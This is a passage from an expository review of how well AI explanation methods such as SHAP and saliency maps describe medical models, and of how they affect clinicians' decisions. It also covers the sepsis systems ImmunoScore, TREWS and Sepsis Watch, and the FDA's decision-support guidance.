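An average score can hide differences between groups of users. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) examined a system that watches videos of robot-assisted prostate removal and rates how skilfully the surgeon stitches. The system also weights each video frame, and surgeons are supposed to learn from the frames with the highest weights. Two trained raters used strict criteria to mark the frames that justified a low rating. For needle handling, for example, they looked for three or more attempts to grasp the needle.

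Kiyasseh and colleagues used the same kind of score as Arun and colleagues. Because the raters marked about 30% of each video, random weights would score roughly 0.30. The system was trained at the University of Southern California. For needle handling, it scored 0.488 there, 0.629 at a German hospital and 0.551 at one in Houston.

The differences between groups also varied by hospital. In California, the explanations were better for surgeons operating on prostates of up to 49 ml (0.54) than on larger ones (0.47). In Germany, both groups scored 0.63, and in Houston, the explanations were better for surgeons operating on the larger prostates (0.63) than on the smaller ones (0.58). A fairness check at one hospital would therefore have been misleading about the other two. Kiyasseh and colleagues do not know whether differences of this size harm surgeons' training.

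The researchers then retrained the system to predict which frames the raters would mark. For needle handling in California, these predictions scored 0.677, and results also improved for the worst-served groups. Results for needle driving, the other skill, improved little. But learning to imitate the raters' marks may make the system's explanations more plausible without making them more faithful, since its skill rating need not depend on the frames it predicts the raters would mark.

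### Planting a shortcut

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know what the map should show. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the hospital tag "MGH" to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. A network that estimated bone age could then use the tag instead of the bones. They also tested stripes and blurred backgrounds as cues, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

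To test whether a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it. They counted the network as dependent on the cue if this switched more than 85% of the predictions to the matching class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%. They then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random images.

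| Hand X-rays with the tag | Slopes | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, and only somewhat less when the network ignored it. An engineer looking at one map would have trouble telling whether the network had used the tag. The tag's sharp, bright edges may explain why it was highlighted either way. The full title of *Feature salience* (2026), a study of watermarks on images, states that a feature's salience, not its informativeness, drives explanations. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

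Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a false cue.

For the faulty classifier, people without this warning gave a median answer of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. People with the warning also gave a median answer of 3 when they saw the maps. Their median fell to 2 only with a different method, which tests how much the predictions depend on a concept the user names, such as stripes.

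These participants were judging dogs, so radiologists might do better with X-rays, where they know what a disease looks like. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is also more optimistic, and argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody has named in advance. Still, Zech and DeGrave found markers highlighted on heat maps from real X-ray models, and a highlighted marker is weak evidence of a shortcut when normal networks produce similar maps, as they did in this experiment. DeGrave confirmed the suspicion by swapping markers, which resembles how Adebayo and colleagues established which networks were faulty. Anyone who suspects a particular cue can run that check without a heat map.

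### Deleting entries from patient records

Nobody can outline the right answer in a table of blood results and diagnoses, so researchers usually approximate it by deleting inputs. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, did this with the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. They trained three kinds of neural network to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and explained about 1,000 randomly chosen cases. If deleting the inputs an explanation calls important lowers the predicted probability by $C$, and deleting the unimportant ones lowers it by $S$, the explanation scores

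$$C\,(1-S).$$

Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.80. Deleting the listed inputs lowers it to 0.30, and deleting all the others instead lowers it to 0.70. The score is 0.50 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.45. A random list might give drops of 0.20 and 0.40, for a score of 0.20 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.12.

Most methods had nine comparisons, one for each combination of three networks and three tasks. Gradient-weighted attention had six because it works only on networks with attention, a component that learns how much weight to give each part of the record. DeepLIFT and GIM are other methods that work backwards through the network.

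| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | – |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

A method that does worse than random highlighting in a third of the comparisons should not be used to show explanations to nurses. LIME may have done badly partly because Fan and colleagues used only 200 altered copies of each case, while Ribeiro and colleagues used thousands. But LIME also did poorly in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), which measured how much of a model's accuracy the top five inputs recover. LIME's top five recovered 31% on a heart disease dataset and 45% on a cervical cancer dataset. Another method that, like LIME, fits a simple model to cases similar to the patient's recovered 100%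 on both.

Fan and colleagues advise against SHAP and LIME for these networks, largely because they are slow. SHAP would take about 300 hours to explain all 137,778 cases in the mortality data. That is a serious obstacle to auditing a whole database, but it is only about eight seconds per patient.

SHAP's nine wins over a random list are encouraging, but a random list is easy to beat. Deletion also creates records unlike any real patient's, so the drop in predicted risk partly reflects how the network responds to such records.

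Deleting one input at a time can be even worse. Suppose a model gives a stroke risk of 0.99 to a patient with three warning signs, 0.98 if any one is missing, and 0.10 if all three are missing. Removing a single sign lowers the risk by only 0.01, so none appears to matter. SHAP tests the signs in every combination and gives each about 0.30. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports this pattern in models that read text. Removing single words changed the output by less than 0.01, and the resulting rankings put filler words too high, while SHAP-type methods ranked the three main stroke cues first. Clinicians who test a model by altering its inputs, as Babic and colleagues suggest, should therefore also try changing several at once.

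An explanation can pass all these tests and still list suppressors, which are inputs the model needs although they are unrelated to the disease, such as age in the blood-pressure example. To avoid this, Haufe and colleagues recommend relating each input separately to the model's output, but *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that this gives no credit to inputs that matter only in combination. If two independent markers are each present in half of patients, and a disease occurs when exactly one of them is present, neither marker predicts the disease alone, but together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* proposes adding causal knowledge to the calculation instead. A hospital would then have to know how the inputs affect one another, which is difficult for a record with hundreds of entries.

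## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Computer tests can show whether an explanation describes a model correctly, but not whether it helps doctors make better decisions. Between April 2022 and January 2023, researchers tested the effect on decisions in a randomised trial with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital inpatients in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term damage to the lungs and airways) was a cause.

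Each participant assessed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to also see image-based explanations, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Any difference between the groups beyond chance therefore comes from the explanations.

Without a model, the participants' accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table shows how far it moved from there.

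| What participants saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points (the rounded figures give 2.2). The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have slightly increased the loss or removed almost two thirds of it. If the true effect is 2.3 points, a trial would need roughly 2,100 participants for the interval to exclude zero.

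Even at face value, a gain of 2.3 points is poor protection, because participants who saw the biased model's explanations were still far less accurate than they had been with no model. If the explanations had exposed the bias, they should also have helped much more with the biased model than with the standard one. They added 1.5 points with the standard model, less than a point below the gain with the biased one.

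### Why more agreement can look like better judgement

Overreliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. An explanation can increase overreliance and still raise average accuracy. Suppose a clinician has to accept or reject a diagnosis that the model gets right with probability $q$. The clinician accepts right diagnoses with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and so makes the correct decision with probability

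$$qa+(1-q)(1-b).$$

An explanation that is merely persuasive raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount $d$. The clinician's accuracy then changes by

$$qd-(1-q)d=(2q-1)d.$$

If a model is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes the clinician 10 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, the clinician's accuracy rises by 4 points. Among 1,000 patients, 70 decisions change from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, though the clinician is no better at telling good advice from bad. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the 30 mistakes affect the patients. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same increase in acceptance adds 8 points, so experiments with very accurate models make persuasive explanations look better than they would with less accurate ones.

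*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps diagnosed more accurately than those who saw only a black-box model's output, but they also overruled the model's mistakes less often.

Studies can show whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong only if they report results for each separately. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports them this way for 85 doctors and medical students, who each judged 80 chest X-rays. For 20 images, participants saw only the model's suggested finding, such as pneumonia. They also saw a Grad-CAM map for another 20, a written explanation for 20 and both for the last 20. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation's content was medically correct, but these ratings did not measure faithfulness.

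Averaged over all the images, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But the maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when a medically sound map accompanied a wrong suggestion or a poor map accompanied a right one. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and explanations that the radiologists had rated highly led participants to agree. When the quality of the map matched that of the advice, the map and text together gave the best results, 4.5 points better than the map alone.

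Kayser's team made many comparisons, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, an average effect of zero should give a hospital little reassurance, because the maps improved decisions for some patients and worsened them for others. To tell which maps matched the advice, a clinician would already have to know when the advice was wrong.

Written explanations led to more overreliance than maps. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a map. This finding is relevant to SHAP lists because some developers now use language models to turn SHAP values into written reports. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a heart-rhythm monitor. A doctor may find a fluent report more persuasive than the bar chart it summarises.

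### Boxes and comparison images

Some of the best evidence for highlighting comes from a 2022 experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the advice, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison, much like the example a prototype model would show.

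| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes on the X-ray | Comparison with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, the advantage of boxes over comparison images was statistically significant. It was unclear which explanation was better when the advice was wrong, partly because the experiment included few such cases. The advice was right three quarters of the time, so these figures give an overall accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with comparison images. Physicians also spent about four seconds less on the advice when they saw boxes.

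The researchers suggest that boxes promote "simple trust", which they measure by how quickly a physician aligns with the advice. Boxes increased this trust whether the advice was right or wrong. That could explain both the higher accuracy and the time saved, but it also suggests that physicians were checking the advice less.

No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the boxes may have helped physicians or the comparison images may have hindered them. The advice was also simulated. Radiologists drew the boxes and made them more precise where the imaginary system was supposed to be confident. Saporta and colleagues found that real heat maps are much less precise. The experiment therefore shows how well-placed boxes can affect physicians' decisions, but current software does not reliably produce such boxes.

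### How much of the benefit comes from the prediction?

Studies often compare clinicians who have no model with clinicians who have both a prediction and an explanation. If the second group does better, the prediction alone may be responsible.

This problem affects the largest recent summary of the evidence on medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. It rated only eight at low risk of bias, and about two thirds of the 51 involved ten or fewer clinicians. Of the 34 that directly measured diagnostic decisions, it counted 23 as positive.

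One of these 23, also among the eight at low risk of bias, is a study of 35 neurosurgeons. They read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's diagnosis, and finally with a SmoothGrad map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the diagnosis and 88.5% with the map. The diagnosis accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points gained. The last 0.8 was not statistically significant, and it could also reflect practice, since the map always came last. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that the map added nothing significant, yet they list the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect. A hospital therefore can't use their count of 23 to judge how often explanations improve decisions.

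Two other studies in the low-risk group are less favourable. In one, 45 emergency doctors used a model with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. The study tested the model and maps together, so it doesn't show whether the maps failed or the predictions added nothing to what the doctors already knew. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The added detail made the system harder to understand, did not affect trust and lowered diagnostic accuracy. This design comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanations, because the researchers varied how much detail the clinicians saw.

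The review's results on safety differ sharply from its other results. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of those six found an improvement. To reduce this error, one had added friction to the decision and the other had shown contrasting explanations. Overreliance is also a risk with interpretable models. In a study of a prototype network, the kind of interpretable model that Rudin favours for images, the explanations made clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions.

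A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Such a tally gives a study of eight people the same weight as one of 400, and a small study may find no difference only because it had too few participants to detect one. Even so, these results make it unlikely that explanations reliably improve performance by a large amount.

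An often-cited success is a system, published in 2018, that warns anaesthetists during surgery when a patient's blood oxygen may soon fall too low and lists the factors behind the risk. Its developers trained it on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations. Anaesthetists predicted episodes of low oxygen better with the system than without it. The developers estimated that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of these episodes, they could anticipate 30% with its help.

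Doubling the number of anticipated episodes would be a substantial benefit, but the anaesthetists received the risk and the list of factors together, so the improvement may come entirely from the risk. The list could still help after a warning by suggesting what to check first, such as a ventilator setting, provided that the anaesthetist remembers that an important input need not be a cause. Measuring how well anaesthetists predict episodes doesn't test this use, because the benefit would appear in what they did after the warning. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method in the field, but they count the lack of evidence from prospective trials among the critical gaps.

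The same difficulty affects an experiment by Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), reported in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. In it, 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely diagnosed strep throat from photographs and symptoms. They had a standard points score for the first four patients and a simulated AI diagnosis for the next four. The AI diagnosis came with one of three explanations: figures on the system's accuracy, bars showing the contributions of signs such as pus and redness, or similar photographs. The clinicians were more accurate with the AI, but they always received an explanation with it. The AI was also always right ($q=1$ in the formula above), so any increase in agreement with it improved accuracy, and the experiment could not have detected overreliance.

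*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. It compared people who saw only the software's predictions with people who also saw which areas of the face influenced them. When the prediction was right, average confidence rose by 0.296 without explanations and by 0.409 with them. When it was wrong, confidence fell by 0.056 without explanations and by 0.154 with them. The explanations seem to have helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, since mere persuasion would have raised confidence in both cases. The standard errors were large, so a bigger study would have to confirm the pattern.

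### A SHAP list next to wrong advice

Most of these experiments used images, but Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested a SHAP bar chart for CORONET, a random forest that advises whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other professionals made decisions on ten invented patients. They saw the model's recommendation and a risk score for all ten, and for the last five they also saw the SHAP bars and a plot that showed where the patient fell among earlier patients.

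Each set included one patient whom the model wrongly recommended sending home. CORONET considers only the severity of COVID-19, but these patients needed hospital care because of their cancer treatment. One had failing kidneys three days after chemotherapy. Of the 23 professionals, 15 followed the wrong advice without an explanation and 11 did when they saw one.

A fall from 65% to 48% might mean that the explanation reduced overreliance, which Wysocki's team lists among the explanation's benefits. But the evidence is weak because each percentage comes from a single patient, all participants saw the patients in the same order, and the difference amounts to four participants. The second patient's need for admission may have been easier to spot.

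The bars also probably couldn't have revealed the mistake, because even a perfectly faithful list leaves out any danger that the model doesn't account for. An on-screen warning that the model omits complications of cancer treatment would have helped these professionals more than the bars did.

The explanations seem to have affected how long the professionals took to decide. When they agreed with the model, they took a median of 38 seconds with an explanation and 48 without. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with one and 61 without, but this difference was not statistically significant. Practice could account for the quicker agreement, since the cases with explanations came last, but it should have made disagreement quicker too. Wysocki and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people who already agree take the explanation as reassurance. They also think the slower disagreement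 could be beneficial, because people who stop to think may be less inclined to follow wrong advice.

The professionals reported no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding. Thirteen of the 23 rated their understanding of when and why the model goes wrong the same with the explanation as without it, and four rated it lower. Helping clinicians notice a model's mistakes is one of the main reasons for showing explanations, and the SHAP chart did not do this for most of the group.

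### Explanations that have to agree with medicine

A newer experiment, in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to separating the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first without help, then with a neural network's recommended dose, and finally with both the recommended dose and an explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. Three specialists had set the reference doses.

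| Eight clinicians, 40 patients | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians made significantly smaller errors with the dose and explanation than with no help, but not significantly smaller than with the dose alone. The four junior clinicians, who had one to three years' experience, improved significantly with the system's help, while the four senior ones barely changed. This is plausible because junior doctors have more to learn from a list of reasons. But the subgroups are very small, and some of the improvement may reflect practice with the same patients, because the explanation always came in the third round.

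The senior clinicians also became more confident, although their doses hardly improved. A survey of confidence alone would have recorded a benefit for both groups.

The team then replaced the explanations for ten patients with faulty ones by shuffling the contributions among the inputs, and experts checked that none of the results made medical sense. The recommended doses stayed the same, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for the junior clinicians.

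The clinicians must therefore have taken in the content of the explanations. If any list of reasons had been enough to reassure them, the shuffled lists would have worked as well as the others. But the test also shows that a bad explanation can make clinicians use the same advice less well, with the danger that they overrule a sound prediction because the reasons given for it look wrong. The benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the harm may be lost confidence rather than worse doses.

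A more dangerous combination is a wrong dose with an explanation that looks right, and the ten-patient test did not include it. The way the team built its explanations makes this combination more likely. They started with a relative of SHAP that also gives numbers to pairs of inputs, which addresses one weakness of ordinary SHAP lists. They then added medical rules to the regression that estimates those numbers. In simplified form, the software chooses the contributions $\alpha$ that minimise

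$$\sum_m w_m\big(\alpha\cdot x_m-y_m\big)^2+\sum_k\lambda_k\,C_k(\alpha).$$

$x_m$ is an altered copy of the patient's record, $y_m$ is the dose the network outputs for that copy, and $w_m$ is the copy's weight. The first sum measures how badly the explanation fits the network. In the second sum, $C_k$ measures how far the explanation breaks a medical rule, and $\lambda_k$ sets the penalty for breaking it.

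Suppose the network wrongly lowers the dose by 0.4 units when a certain glucose reading is high. Without the rules, the explanation shows −0.4 for that reading. If a rule penalises negative values by $\lambda$ times their square, the explanation shows $-0.4/(1+\lambda)$ instead, which is −0.1 when $\lambda$ is 3. The network still lowers the dose by 0.4, but the doctor sees a much smaller sign of the error.

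In one of He and colleagues' own cases, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation gave this combination as a reason for a lower dose. He and colleagues call that an error in the explanation, and their rules reversed the sign. But if the network did lower the dose for this reason, the original explanation was faithful and the correction hid a fault in the network. To find out, someone would have to change these entries and run the network again.

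After the team added the rules, three specialists judged 74.3% of the items fully correct, compared with 52.5% before. The software's ten highest-ranked inputs also included, on average, more of those the specialists considered most important. Both results measure plausibility, so the rules may have made the explanations describe the network better, by removing noise from the estimates, or worse.

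The rules could explain why the junior clinicians improved. A list that must agree with medical guidelines may remind an inexperienced doctor of those guidelines, regardless of what the network calculated. This would benefit patients, but the benefit would come from the guidelines, and a hospital could provide it without presenting the list as an account of the model's reasoning.

### What clinicians like

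Doctors and nurses want explanations. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025), a review of studies of health professionals, reports that they care most about explanations of individual predictions, especially which inputs mattered and how much. In the CORONET experiment, 20 of the 23 participants wanted to know which inputs had contributed to the recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was, which a SHAP chart does not show.

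Clinicians often like SHAP. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals about a planned system that would warn of worsening heart failure. Each saw the same patient's predicted risk explained in three ways. Most preferred the SHAP chart because it was easy to take in. They found counterfactuals useful as a guide to action; these describe how the patient's values would have to differ for the prediction to change. They found anchors too superficial.

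Yet a doctor can learn more about the model from an anchor that holds without exception than from a SHAP list. The interviews could not show this because the participants discussed one patient and did not have to predict the model's output for another.

Liking an explanation doesn't protect against overreliance either. In one study that Ud Din's team reviewed, clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases and agreed with the model on 86% of the deliberately misclassified cases. Participants in Kayser's experiment ranked written explanations first and saliency maps last, behind no explanation. They also judged the model with maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. Yet the text led them to accept more wrong suggestions.

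Clinicians may not notice how an explanation affects them. The 220 physicians who saw either boxes or comparison images rated the two kinds of explanation as similarly useful, even though accuracy when the advice was correct differed by 7.5 points between them. In another study in Ud Din's review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood what the software showed them.

Developers nevertheless tend to cite the approval of a small panel, often 5 to 12 clinicians, as evidence for a new explanation. Khalid's team asked 12 cardiologists about the heart-rhythm monitor and reported that 11 (91.7%) trusted the system more with its explanations. With a sample this small, the true share among similar cardiologists could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. A larger panel would narrow that range but would still measure only trust. If the monitor gave a wrong diagnosis, cardiologists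 who trusted it more would be less likely to catch the mistake.

A small panel can also miss a serious problem by chance. If an explanation would mislead one clinician in ten, a panel of five would include none of those clinicians 59% of the time, and a panel of twelve would include none 28% of the time. Even a clinician prone to the error would not reveal it if every example shown were correct.

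More trust is good only if the advice is correct. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven studies of medical images. Trust rose with explanations in four and changed little or not at all in two, and the remaining study had no clear result. The broader review of clinicians' performance points out that explanations sometimes reduced trust when they accompanied wrong advice. A hospital would want that reduction, but a developer who reports only average trust would count it as a failure.

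Interviews are more useful when participants can see the model's mistakes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used several kinds of explanation for a system that estimates how far a cancer has spread. One kind let them check individual tumours against the scan, and their confidence fell when they found errors. They could not use it to check how the system got from the tumours to the stage of the cancer. They most trusted another kind, whose steps resembled their own reasoning, though it took more effort to read.

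## Explanations in hospital systems and in the law

In experiments, researchers can add or remove an explanation and compare the results. But a hospital buys or builds a whole system, in which the explanation comes with a risk estimate, a response procedure and some training. The role of the explanation varies widely across three American sepsis systems, and their evaluations reveal little about its effect.

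### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's public file on the software of that name. The doctor sees a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. The screen also lists the measurements that raised the score, those that lowered it and those that were unavailable, sorted by SHAP value.

A sample screen shows a patient with a score of 92. The measurements that raised the score include a breathing rate of 63 and a systolic blood pressure of 77. Those that lowered it include a white blood cell count of 11.5, which many laboratories would mark as slightly high. The explanation may still be correct, because SHAP compares the patient with the 2,366 training patients, whose doctors had all ordered a blood culture. A count of 11.5 could be abnormal and still be reassuring in that group.

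The software estimates each SHAP value from 100 random rounds and uses the same random seed every time, so the same data always produce the same list. This prevents the changes between runs that Hwang and colleagues measured, but it doesn't remove the sampling error. Suppose an input's effect varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of 100 rounds then has a standard error of 0.01. If the exact shares of two inputs are 0.030 and 0.025 and their errors are independent, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is

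$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.030-0.025}{0.01\sqrt2}\right)\approx 0.36,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a fixed seed, a doctor who reopened the chart would see the same wrong order again.

Prenosis, the manufacturer, also tested how measurement errors affect the score. It simulated 1,000 versions of each validation patient's record with realistic errors, such as up to 4 breaths a minute in the breathing rate. The score changed little. The five analyses covered the score, its accuracy and the risk categories, but not the order of the lists. The top reason can change even when the prediction barely does, as the example with lactate and blood pressure showed.

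The clinical validation covered 746 patients at three hospitals. The AUC was 0.81, above the target of 0.75. Seven of the 232 patients in the lowest risk category had sepsis, compared with 23 of the 33 in the highest. Laboratories measured two of the inputs from frozen blood samples, and researchers calculated the scores afterwards, so the scores could not have influenced treatment. The ImmunoScore separated patients by risk, but the study can't show whether the score or its lists improve care. In *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues therefore describe better decisions and outcomes only as a possibility.

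### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, an early warning system for sepsis that Bayesian Health now sells. The FDA cleared its sepsis flag, which Medical Device Network describes as one part of the TREWS platform, on 30 April 2026. With the clearance letter, FDA (2026) published Bayesian Health's summary of its evidence, which compares the flag with the ImmunoScore.

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's sepsis flag |
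|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Once, when a doctor orders it | Throughout the hospital stay |
| Intended patients | Adults with suspected sepsis | Adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
| Inputs | Up to 22 | 115 |
| Main output | Score and risk category | "Sepsis Risk High" |

Clinicians who open the flag see a summary of factors "potentially contributing" to it. This wording is more cautious than claiming to give the model's reasons, but it makes the summary harder to test. The inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, which can reflect what a doctor already suspects. The summary could therefore present the doctor's own suspicion as a reason for the flag. The ImmunoScore's makers reduced this problem by leaving treatments out.

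The validation study covered 7,732 hospital visits. The system flagged 185 of the 233 visits with sepsis (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset, and it raised no flag in 89.5% of the visits without sepsis. Bayesian Health had wanted the lower end of the confidence interval for the 79.4% figure to exceed 80%, but it was 74.2%. The FDA still cleared the device based on all the evidence, including how the individual flags performed.

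Only 221 of the 1,895 flags were correct, or about 7.6 false flags for each correct one. An explanation could be valuable if it helped clinicians dismiss the false flags without missing patients with sepsis. The validation compared the flags with later diagnoses and didn't measure whether explanations helped in this way. The company tested whether users could understand and operate the device, but its summary gives no separate results for false flags.

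24x7, a trade magazine, repeats a Johns Hopkins claim that TREWS has reduced hospital deaths by nearly 20%. The figure seems to come from a study in *Nature Medicine*. According to AI CERTs, that study covered about 591,000 encounters at five hospitals and associated a prompt response to alerts with an 18.7% relative reduction in mortality. But doctors might respond sooner to patients with clearer symptoms, or when the ward is less busy, and those patients could do better for other reasons. The association therefore doesn't establish that TREWS prevented the deaths, and it can't separate the effect of the listed factors from that of the alert.

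### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch on 5 November 2018, after more than two years of preparation. Every hour, its deep learning model estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed a web application that displays emergency patients and a procedure for using the model's output to guide treatment.

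In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak and colleagues write that such systems require "new mechanisms of trust and accountability" and set out eight steps for introducing one. Trust then depends on how the hospital tests and manages the system, as well as on what a clinician can read on a screen.

*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, reports that researchers later tested the model on 205,005 encounters at another health system, Summa Health. At Duke, the system was available 99.34% of the time during a six-month pilot, or offline for about 29 hours. The review also credits the system with improving treatment. But the figures it quotes, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, date from before the launch, so they can't show an improvement without comparable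 figures from afterwards.

A before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of the model, the application and the new procedure. To isolate the effect of explanations, a hospital could show them with a randomly chosen half of the flags. Deaths would be a difficult outcome to use, because a trial would need about 39,000 sepsis patients for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in mortality from 15% to 14%. For the same chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 70% in the share of false flags that clinicians correctly dismissed, it would need about 700 false flags, or somewhat more because each clinician judges several. Bayesian Health's validation study produced 1,674 false flags. The researchers would also have to check that clinicians didn't dismiss more of the correct flags.

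### When decision support escapes FDA review

In the United States, the best-known legal requirement to explain a software recommendation applies only to medical software that is to be exempt from FDA regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

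The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It revised this guidance on 6 and 29 January, and its website lists it as final. The guidance isn't binding, but the criteria are law. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output include relevant patient information and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient.

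One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, with an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails the fourth criterion because the developer doesn't disclose the inputs adequately, gives too little detail about the data used for development and validation, and doesn't identify the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A SHAP list could address the third fault and perhaps part of the first, but a doctor couldn't learn from it whether the training data included patients like theirs.

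A feature list is not always necessary either. Another of the FDA's examples, software for patients with kidney failure, meets the criterion by showing how the patient's data match treatment guidelines. The doctor can then check those guidelines, which are independent of the software.

Neither approach would exempt a sepsis alarm. The FDA classifies software that raises sepsis alerts as a device. It thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and it warns that urgency makes people more likely to over-rely on automated advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA used to treat urgency under the third criterion and still hasn't settled which decisions count as time-critical.

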